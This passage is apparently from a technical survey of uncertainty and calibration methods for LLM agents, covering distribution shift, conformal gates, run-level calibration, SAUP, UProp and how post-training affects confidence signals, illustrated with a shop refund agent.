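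$$\log\frac{P(\text{success}\mid e)}{P(\text{failure}\mid e)} = \log\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} + \sum_j \log\frac{P(e_j\mid\text{success})}{P(e_j\mid\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, and a certain tool error occurs in 20% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones. Seeing that error lowers the estimated chance of success to 67%. Combining several signals this way treats them as independent once the outcome is known, so related signals can count twice.

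Vazhentsev and colleagues measured ranking by rejecting up to half of the runs, most uncertain first, and comparing the results with those of a perfect order, which scores 1, and a random order, which scores 0. Structured Bayesian Fusion, a version that also uses run length, averaged 0.450 across the 15 environments when trained and tested on the same setup.

They then kept the tasks the same and changed the model, the software around it, or both. In a separate test, they moved between coding datasets. The simple version of their method lost nothing on average when it used the agent's stated confidence, and lost 0.016 when it used a signal from token probabilities. Structured Bayesian Fusion lost 0.064, and an ordinary logistic regression lost 0.191. A simple combination of signals may therefore keep working after a change of model or tools, while one with more fitted parameters can depend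 on details of the old setup. None of these tests compared the same model before and after a provider's update, though switching to a different model is probably a larger change.

Changing the tasks was harder. When Vazhentsev and colleagues moved the methods between WebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, scores fell by 0.08 to 0.23 but remained useful. Between simulated household tasks and software engineering, the ranking was close to random. Missing checks don't explain this, because the methods used only tool checks that existed in both domains. But the same check can mean different things in each domain. A failed test in programming may be a normal step towards a working fix, while a failed action in a household task may show that the agent has gone wrong.

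For web and desktop tasks, Vazhentsev and colleagues needed only unlabelled runs to rescale the new uncertainty scores to the old scale, which brought the simple method close to its best result. Rescaling was not enough between household tasks and software, but after they updated the method with 10 to 15 labelled runs, it ranked outcomes better than the raw uncertainty score.

New labels can restore the ranking of a combined score if some of its parts still carry information, because the developer can change how much each part counts. A single entropy score can only be given a new cut-off or a new scale, and neither restores its ranking. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. It gave Structured Bayesian Fusion the lowest average calibration error of the methods they compared, but left its ranking within each test unchanged.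 Their main experiments scored finished runs, so the results show how well a reviewer could sort completed work.

### Requests with several right answers

An uncertainty signal can also lose its meaning when the new requests have more than one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$. The mismatch has two parts:

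$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \log p_i}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{several right answers}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one. If a question has exactly one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and ignorance is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees some ignorance, because no answer has a very high probability. Low entropy usually means that the model's most likely answer is right, but only if its high-probability answers are rarely wrong.

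With several right answers, neither inference holds. Tomov and colleagues prove this by considering any distribution $p$ that a model gives over $K$ answers. The true distribution might equal $p$, which makes ignorance zero. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under $p$. That probability is at most $1/K$, so ignorance is at least $\log K$. Because $p$ is the same in both cases, no calculation from $p$ alone can distinguish them.

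Suppose the shop's agent proposes a replacement in seven of ten samples and a refund in the other three. If the policy allows either and the true split is also seven to three, the agent's ignorance is zero. If the policy allows only a refund, its ignorance is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ nats. The semantic entropy is 0.61 nats in both cases.

Tomov and colleagues tested this with six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, estimating the true distributions from how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. They measured how well semantic entropy ranks questions by the model's ignorance, on a scale that works like the AUROC. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia with one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of questions with several right answers and 0.57 to 0.67 on another.

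These figures probably overstate the problem for a gate. One question is to name a princess in *Frozen*, and the estimated split is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but this measure rates it as highly ignorant because it never says "Anna". A shop doesn't need its agent to choose permitted actions in any particular proportion, but it does need a way to avoid stopping the agent over a harmless choice, and the proof shows that samples alone can't provide one. Tomov and colleagues also leave out ambiguity that a clearer question would resolve. When a customer hasn't said which pair of shoes was damaged, disagreement between samples is a good reason to ask which one.

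Internal states might offer information that the output distribution lacks. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compares a model's internal activity on matched pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences to find directions that represent ambiguity. Fine-tuning models mainly along those directions greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy on question answering. Better calibration doesn't establish better ranking, though. In the experiments of Tomov and colleagues, probes that predicted ignorance from internal states scored at most 0.65 on the harder set of questions with several answers.

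### Repairing a gate

The simplest repair is to check new cases and set the cut-off again. For a 10% error limit at 95% confidence, the shop needs at least 29 checked cases even if it finds no errors. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama from a broad set of exam questions to the science questions, 25 labels from the new set were too few to certify any cut-off. The gate passed 28% of questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

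The labels also have to be right. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of them at random, Qwen's coverage on the science questions fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 9%. The random flips made the gate too cautious because most of them marked correct answers as wrong. Mistakes that staff share with the agent would make it too permissive. If the staff also count the return window from delivery, they will mark every late refund as correct, and recalibration will set the threshold as if those refunds were correct.

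Separate cut-offs for each type of action protect against a changing mix, but each type needs its own labels. To have 95% confidence in five cut-offs at once, the shop could test each at 99% confidence (the Bonferroni correction). Each type then needs at least 44 checked cases without an error for a 10% limit, or 459 for a 1% limit. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, the shop would need to go through about 57,000 calls to find 459 irreversible ones. It may therefore have too few cases to certify a strict limit for the actions that need one most.

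For small groups, Salem and colleagues use the cut-off of a larger group, which is guaranteed to limit the error rate only on average across that larger group. Their full method, which sets a cut-off for each level of difficulty, kept the error rate within the target in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama. It reduced coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

Adaptive conformal methods adjust as outcomes arrive. Li cites adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès developed for data that changes over time. After each case, it updates the miss rate that it uses to build the next set:

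$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{miss}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last set left out the right action and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009 and makes the next set larger, while a success raises the rate by 0.001. One miss in every ten cases keeps it steady.

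This brings the long-run share of misses close to the target without assuming exchangeability. However, the shop has to learn the right action in every case, and soon enough to adjust. A long-run average also allows errors to cluster just after a change, which is a problem if each one sends away money that the shop can't recover. Li also mentions weighted methods, which can give more influence to past cases that resemble the current ones. These methods need a good measure of resemblance and enough similar cases.

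An alarm can at least show when to recalibrate. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model chose each option in its last 50 decisions with how often it had chosen that option before. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in answer frequencies that alarms based on confidence or on the text of the request had missed. A shop could track the share of cases that end in a refund, without checking whether each decision was correct.

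A request's unfamiliarity is a less reliable warning. Saeed and colleagues left distance from familiar data out of their risk score because some unfamiliar requests were easy, and the models gave wrong answers with high confidence to some knowledge questions that looked much like the familiar data.

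## From single steps to whole runs

A gate that keeps the error rate per step at 1% can still let many runs fail. Suppose the shop's agent takes twenty steps to settle a complicated return, each step is right 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes the whole run fail. If errors occur independently, $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, of runs succeed. If instead 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest at none, 99% succeed. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, so the shop cannot predict its success rate from that alone.

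False stops accumulate too. A gate that wrongly stops 5% of correct actions will interrupt 64% of flawless twenty-step runs if the stops are independent ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). To interrupt only 5% of those runs, it would need a false-stop rate of 0.26% per step. Clustering also reduces the number of interrupted runs, but flawless runs still trigger an average of one staff check each, which costs the shop €3. Gating only the refund would avoid most of this cost, if any doubt about the case is still detectable at that step.

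### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and runs. Let $c_t$ be the confidence in step $t$, and let $Y_t$ be 1 if the step is right and 0 otherwise. Step confidence is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p.$$

For a run, the developer wants an estimate $\hat R(h_t)$ of the chance that the whole run will succeed, based on the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. With $Y = 1$ for a successful run, that estimate is calibrated if

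$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat R(h_t) = r) = r$$

at every step separately, counting only the runs that get that far.

Multiplying calibrated step confidences does not generally give a calibrated estimate for the run. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent whose success depends on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each is right half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences and their product are the same, but the run always fails. For any two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes,

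$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The proof assumes that an agent can't repair a wrong step, although real agents often retry a failed lookup. A developer could avoid this problem by counting a step as right only if the run can still succeed after it. But nobody can observe during the run whether it can still succeed, and that is close to what the developer was trying to estimate.

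Lin and colleagues measured the effect on ALFWorld's text-based household tasks, where a planning program can tell whether each step takes the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of Qwen3.5-9B's steps gave a prediction that 49% of runs would have no such error in the first 20 steps, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The predictions were too low because errors clustered in some runs.

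Multiplying the agent's own confidences adds a different error, which can work in the opposite direction. An agent that reports 99% confidence in each step but is right 97% of the time appears to have an 82% chance of completing twenty independent steps without a mistake, but its real chance is 54%. When Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per question grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 per chain. In the one condition where they found correlated errors, the model's overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the correlation. A developer who wants to multiply confidences should first check that they are well calibrated.

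### Confidence along the run

To measure calibration during a run, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, such as the end of a step, the agent estimates its chance of completing the task. TC-ECE is the ordinary expected calibration error of these estimates, pooled over all checkpoints, with each estimate compared to the final outcome of its run. It needs labels only for final outcomes, so it works on the many benchmarks that don't label single steps.

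Pooling checkpoints can hide errors, however. Suppose an agent always estimates its chance of success at 50%, but 70% of the runs that reach step 1 succeed and 30% of those that reach step 10 do. With equal numbers of checkpoints from the two steps, the TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each step (the average estimate minus the success rate). A positive gap means overconfidence.

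Two models answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps per question, and two others did ALFWorld tasks in up to 50 steps per task. The table compares the models' stated confidence in the success of the task with the outcomes.

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run | TC-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.125 |
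| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.650 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. This is probably partly because successful runs tend to finish early. Suppose an agent always puts its chance of success at 70%, and 70 of 100 runs succeed. If 65 of those successes finish within ten steps, only five of the remaining 35 runs will succeed, so the same estimate is now 56 points too high. Llama raised its estimates when it should have lowered them. Its late gap means they averaged at least 83% near the step limit, well above its early estimates.

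Recalibrating on all checkpoints together did not solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. For Llama, it reduced the TC-ECE to nearly zero by setting almost every estimate to 11%, the share of checkpoints that came from successful runs. Estimates that barely vary are as useless for a gate as the flat signal in the first section.

Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. On ALFWorld, the step number predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. Llama's 0.293 is below 0.5 because its stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked outcomes better than the step number for Gemini. For Qwen2.5-32B, the AUROCs were 0.591 and 0.562, too close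 to establish a difference.

The step number predicted outcomes well on ALFWorld because failing runs continue towards the step limit. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A gate based on the step number would in effect be a time limit. It could flag a case that takes too long, but it would give the same score to a correct and an incorrect refund at step eight. These AUROCs also pool checkpoints from different steps, so they don't show how well stated confidence separates successful runs from failing ones at the same step, which a live gate would need to do.

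A warning late in a run may come too late to help. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. The agents' average confidence in that first wrong action was about 0.85. For Qwen, the published figures suggest an average of about 0.74 over all early steps, so its confidence was probably no lower than usual when it made its first mistake. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to being as close to the goal as it had been before the error. But at most one in ten succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps lost on recovery.

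### Random numbers in place of confidence

Run length can also make a combined confidence score look better than it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had GPT-5.1 report its confidence at every step of a task, then multiplied the values to predict whether the run would succeed. One control multiplied random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of the confidences, and another used only 1 divided by the number of steps. The table gives the range of AUROCs over three ways of prompting the agent, with 100 tasks from each benchmark. REAL has tasks on simulated copies of real websites.

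| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| One divided by the number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, random numbers did about as well as the agent's confidences, and run length alone did better. Each additional factor below 1 makes the product smaller, so longer runs get lower scores. Failed ALFWorld runs were longer, so even random numbers tended to score them lower. Matsnev's written formula takes a root of the product, which would remove most of this effect. But the calibration errors reported for the random scores imply values close to zero, which fits multiplication without the root.

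A high AUROC for a product of confidences therefore shows only that the score separates failed runs from successful ones. The score must have a higher AUROC than run length to show that the confidences themselves carry information. On WebShop, it was higher by 0.02 to 0.05 under each way of prompting. On REAL, the product clearly beat both controls under only one of the three prompts.

How confidence values are combined can matter more than the values themselves. With the simplest prompt on ALFWorld, Matsnev got an AUROC of 0.65 by averaging the confidences, 0.71 by taking the lowest, 0.85 by taking the last, and 0.91 by multiplying them. A developer who picked the method with the highest AUROC would have chosen multiplication, which mostly measured the length of the run.

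A live gate cannot use a run's final length. When failing runs continue to the step limit, that length also partly reveals the outcome. The gate can use a running product, but this shrinks with each step, so it behaves much like a step counter. In the ALFWorld tests by Lin and colleagues, the running product had an AUROC of 0.732 for Qwen3.5-9B, close to the step number's 0.755. For Llama, the running product's AUROC was 0.662, clearly worse than the step number's.

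### Doubt about the request, the action and the observation

Products and averages treat doubt at every step alike, although its source may differ. As the first section described, Oh and colleagues give the request, each action and each observation its own term. The sum follows from the chain rule for entropy:

$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[U(A_i \mid \text{history}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, \text{state})\bigr].$$

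$A_i$ is the agent's action at turn $i$, $O_i$ is the observation returned by the user or a tool, and the state includes the conversation and the database. The agent could respond differently to each term, by asking the customer about an unclear request, asking staff how to apply the policy, or checking a doubtful price against another source.

On its own, a run's total entropy is a poor guide to whether the agent should act. Suppose the agent hasn't been told which pair arrived damaged and proposes a refund of €140 with probability 0.7 and €60 with probability 0.3. If it refunds at once, that action adds 0.88 bits to the total. If it asks the customer first, the question may add nothing, the reply adds 0.88 bits if the odds are the same, and the refund that follows adds nothing. Both totals are 0.88 bits, but only the agent that asked has the information to refund the right amount. A gate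 should therefore use the uncertainty that remains just before the refund, which is 0.88 bits in the first run and zero in the second.

Oh and colleagues criticise existing methods for ignoring this effect of information. They plotted average action uncertainty over runs on τ²-bench and found that it did not reliably separate failures from successes. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. The observation term is also hard to estimate. The benchmark uses another language model to play the customer, and the agent's probabilities for the customer's messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them.

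### How a guess becomes a fact

Uncertainty can fall without the agent learning anything, because later steps may treat an earlier guess as settled. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one component of a system passes a result to the next. Suppose an agent gives three possible search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it always sends the most likely query, the search tool receives the same text in both cases. The entropy of the choice was 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, but the query doesn't include that information.

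The same can happen inside a single agent when it reads its own notes. Suppose the shop's agent reads the complaint and writes "damaged item: the €140 pair" in the case record, although it would have named the €60 pair in three samples out of ten. Five steps later it proposes a refund of €140 with a probability of 0.999. The entropy at the amount is about 0.01 bits, and ten samples from that point will almost certainly agree. If the customer meant the €60 pair, the mistake was a varying error when the agent wrote the note but a repeated error by the time of the refund, so a gate that checks only the refund will let it through.

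Shi and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a result should be passed along with it. In a small experiment, they had a model with about 1.5 billion parameters search the web to answer HotpotQA questions, and they sampled 20 answers to each question. They tested how well a classifier could identify the questions with high semantic entropy when given different information about the answer. The model's internal state worked better than the answer alone, the answer with a numerical score, or the answer with a written description of the uncertainty.

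This shows that the internal state retains information about disagreement between samples, but not that passing on that information prevents wrong actions. Many commercial models also don't expose their internal states. Doubt is easier to pass on as text, but the evidence that this helps is weak. One of Matsnev's prompting methods kept the agent's past confidence levels and explanations in its history. Averaged over five models and five sets of tasks, 27.8% of runs succeeded with this method and 28.6% without it.

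For the shop, a simple alternative is to attach the uncertainty score to the note that names the damaged pair. The gate on the refund could then check both that score and the refund's own score. This requires knowing which earlier steps the refund depends on, and those are easier to trace when the agent fills in fixed fields than when it writes free text.

### Methods that carry doubt forward

Two methods try to account for earlier doubt automatically. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties $U_i$ of the $N$ steps in a weighted root mean square:

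$$U_{\text{agent}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}.$$

$U_i$ is computed from the average log-probability of the tokens in step $i$. Squaring the uncertainties gives a single doubtful step more influence. For three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.33 and the unweighted root mean square is 0.47, while checking only the last step would give 0.1.

The weight $W_i$ is larger when the agent seems to have gone off course. A small language model measures how far the work has moved from the question and how poorly the latest observation fits the action. In the full version, a hidden Markov model uses these distances to infer whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o, which answered questions using web searches. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the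 three models.

| Method | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-step method | 0.60–0.71 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Unweighted root mean square | 0.58–0.72 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Weights from distances alone | 0.76–0.81 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.62–0.66 |
| SAUP with learned weights | 0.78–0.81 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.63–0.67 |

The largest gain was 0.19, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, SAUP scored 0.778, while the best single-step method scored 0.772 and a plain geometric mean scored 0.785. The learned weights require people to label how far agents have strayed, which Zhao and colleagues describe as slow and costly. Distances alone gave most of the gain on StrategyQA without those labels, so a developer might start with them. Zhao and colleagues did not compare SAUP with simply counting steps,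 so some of its advantage could come from run length.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, address the hidden guess more directly. They split the uncertainty about a decision $y_t$, given only the original request $x$, into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{doubt at this step}} + \underbrace{I(y_t;\, y_{1:t-1} \mid x)}_{\text{doubt inherited from earlier steps}}.$$

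The last term is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. In the refund example, the agent has almost no doubt once the case record names the €140 pair. But if it started again from the customer's message, it would refund €140 seven times in ten and €60 the other three. The total uncertainty is therefore about 0.9 bits, and nearly all of it comes from the earlier decisions.

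Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, picks one to continue with, and repeats this until the run ends. It estimates the inherited doubt from how much the unchosen decisions differ from the chosen one. In Duan and colleagues' approximation, the probabilities of the later decision cancel out, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether a different early choice would have changed the later action. If the shop's agent could start by reading the policy or by looking up the order, UProp may count that harmless choice as inherited doubt about the refund.

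Duan and colleagues tested UProp on operating-system tasks, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, with models including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3. They report that it improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over single-step methods whose scores they combined across steps. They also correct for the number of steps, because uncertainty inherited from earlier steps otherwise accumulates in longer runs.

The method needs token probabilities and many samples. Ten samples at each of eight steps over five runs would take 400 model calls and about 40 tool calls. A live gate could apply the same calculation to just the run in progress, with 80 model calls and no extra tool calls. However, the proof that the estimate approaches the true uncertainty assumes many runs, and the shop can safely repeat runs only on a test copy of its systems.

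## What post-training does to the signals

Every score described so far comes from a model's token probabilities or its samples, and training shapes both. Pretraining, the initial training on text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, write responses that people prefer, or solve tasks with checkable answers. Agents almost always run on post-trained models, so a gate has to use whatever signal remains after post-training.

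### Why pretraining favours calibration

A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability it gave to the text that came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this also pushes the model towards calibrated agreement between samples, although nobody trains for that directly. The paper groups answers by meaning and uses the share in the largest group, called the agreement score, as the model's confidence.

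Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could scale down every wording of the answer until the total is 60%, and scale up everything else to fill the gap. Its loss then rises by $\ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154$ nats where the answer was right and falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$ where it was wrong. On average, the loss changes by

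$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 = -0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

In general, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every response in the largest group by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $c$ is the group's share and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss.

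Applying that theorem to real models requires assuming that pretraining rarely misses an improvement that is easy to learn. The relevant improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first token, because it has to start favouring or avoiding an answer at that token. A model can probably do this for the capital of France, but not for a problem that takes a page of working to solve.

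The questions also have to resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their theory to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Questions about a shop's own return policy may be just as far from the pretraining data.

### Why rewards need not

Training on rewards has a different optimum. Suppose that, given what the agent has read, €140 is the right refund in 60% of cases and €60 in the other 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the agent proposes €140 with a probability of 0.6. But if each right refund earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, proposing €140 with probability $q$ earns

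$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

on average, which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy is to propose €140 every time. All ten samples then agree, although four refunds in ten are wrong.

When several responses are right, any mixture of them earns the full reward, so an optimal policy can spread its probability across them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far with its stronger claim that, unless training explicitly encourages entropy, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. A model can keep varying its wording, or its choice between two permitted actions, after it has stopped showing any doubt about the amount.

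Scoring can also discourage a model from abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a training reward treats handovers to staff the same way, the agent may learn to avoid them, which would remove disagreement that would otherwise have appeared among its samples.

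### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The models answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence, and on the math problems they also answered after step-by-step reasoning. This produced more than 650 evaluations.

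| Model | Short answer or sentence | Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | nearly always well calibrated | underconfident |
| Post-trained | often overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on mostly competition-level problems |

Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the stages of post-training. The base model and a version tuned to imitate good responses were fairly well calibrated. The third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in each pair, and it was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this pattern because imitation uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

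Step-by-step reasoning made even base models poorly calibrated, although they had never been trained on rewards. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often had only a weak plurality. If six of an agent's ten samples reach the right refund and the other four reach different wrong ones, the right refund gets an agreement score of only 0.6, even though it is nearly certain to be right. A gate with a cut-off of 0.8 would stop it. The developer can fix this by lowering the cut-off, provided that wrong refunds score lower still.

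Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. For each of five base models, they trained a small add-on to state the model's likely final answers without any working. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, the models were well calibrated where the add-on learned this easily and poorly calibrated where it didn't, which was mostly with step-by-step reasoning. These experiments measured only calibration, so they don't show how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

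### What early studies of preference training found

Researchers knew that preference training affected calibration well before they had a theory to explain it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while versions trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 on one of two options becomes 0.86. With two options, raising the temperature doesn't change how questions rank by confidence, so the training seems to have distorted the scale of the probabilities more than their order. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change could not repair.

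In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI documented that preference training harmed that model's calibration too. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that preference training generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. They also measured agreement among ten samples in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 Chat. The table gives the range of calibration errors across these five models, before and after fitting a temperature to the scores.

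| Questions | Calibration error of agreement | After fitting a temperature |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.07–0.15 | 0.07–0.12 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.18–0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.41–0.45 | 0.30–0.37 |

A fitted temperature helped much less here than it did for Kadavath and colleagues. One likely reason is that they adjusted the probabilities of the answer options, while Tian and colleagues had only counts of samples. If all ten samples agree, their answer scores 1 and every alternative scores 0, so no fitted temperature can change the scores. Drawing new samples at a higher temperature could reveal alternatives, but many reasoning models don't support this. A higher temperature would also add randomness to every token of a tool call, including the order number.

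*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this history. In that study, LLaMA 7B was tuned on instructions and then on preferences. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, especially when the instructions were synthetic, and preference training did no significant further harm.

Two details may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues did their preference training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had limited the damage to calibration. They also measured calibration when models predicted ordinary text, names in Wikipedia and multiple-choice answers, which differ greatly from the instructions used for tuning. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only on questions like the training data, so training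 a model to imitate a narrow set of responses can harm its calibration on other questions.

### When ten samples give one answer

Post-training can also remove the disagreement that sampling methods measure. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples from the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, while token entropy from a single response reached 0.603 on the same subset. Over the full set, token entropy scored 0.599 and semantic entropy 0.548, so neither would have made a strong gate.

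Token probabilities can keep information that samples lose. Suppose an agent proposes a refund of €140 with probability 0.7 and €60 with probability 0.3, and post-training sharpens these probabilities as a temperature of 0.25 would. The probability of €140 rises to 0.967, and the chance that ten samples all say €140 rises from 3% to 72%. If the right refund is €60, ten samples that would usually have disagreed before post-training will now usually all repeat the same error. The token probabilities still distinguish this case from one where the agent gives €140 a probability of 0.999.

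Liu's measurements are consistent with this. Along one chain of training, average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after instruction tuning and 0.776 after DPO, about two-thirds of the base model's value. The share of questions with a single group varied much more between models. The table gives that share for the first 200 TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After all post-training |
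|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not released | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Zephyr version | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 version | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Liu names DPO as the main cause. In both chains where Liu could separate the stages, the rate rose more at the DPO stage, but only by 2.5 and 0.5 points. These increases aren't enough to identify which part of Qwen's post-training produced a rate of 28.5%. The comparison with the base model is also of little use in judging whether the base model's score would work in a gate. Base Qwen's ten samples fell into 9.3 groups on average, so nearly every answer counted as different. A score that is almost always at its maximum can rank answers as badly as one that is almost always zero.

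The share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group depends heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. The main method merged answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. For the same 200 Qwen questions, entailment models found a single group in only 6% to 9% of cases. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of the answers, gave 79% on the full set. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the character method gave 1.0%, while two embedding models gave 78% and 92% on a subset of 50 questions. The two embedding models' group counts per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu reads this as independent confirmation that answers had become uniform, but it is a problem for a gate because the two models would flag different cases.

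Answer length also affects the single-group rate. The main tests capped answers at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 reduced Qwen's rate from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts share fewer character pairs. All the models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most ran in a compressed form.

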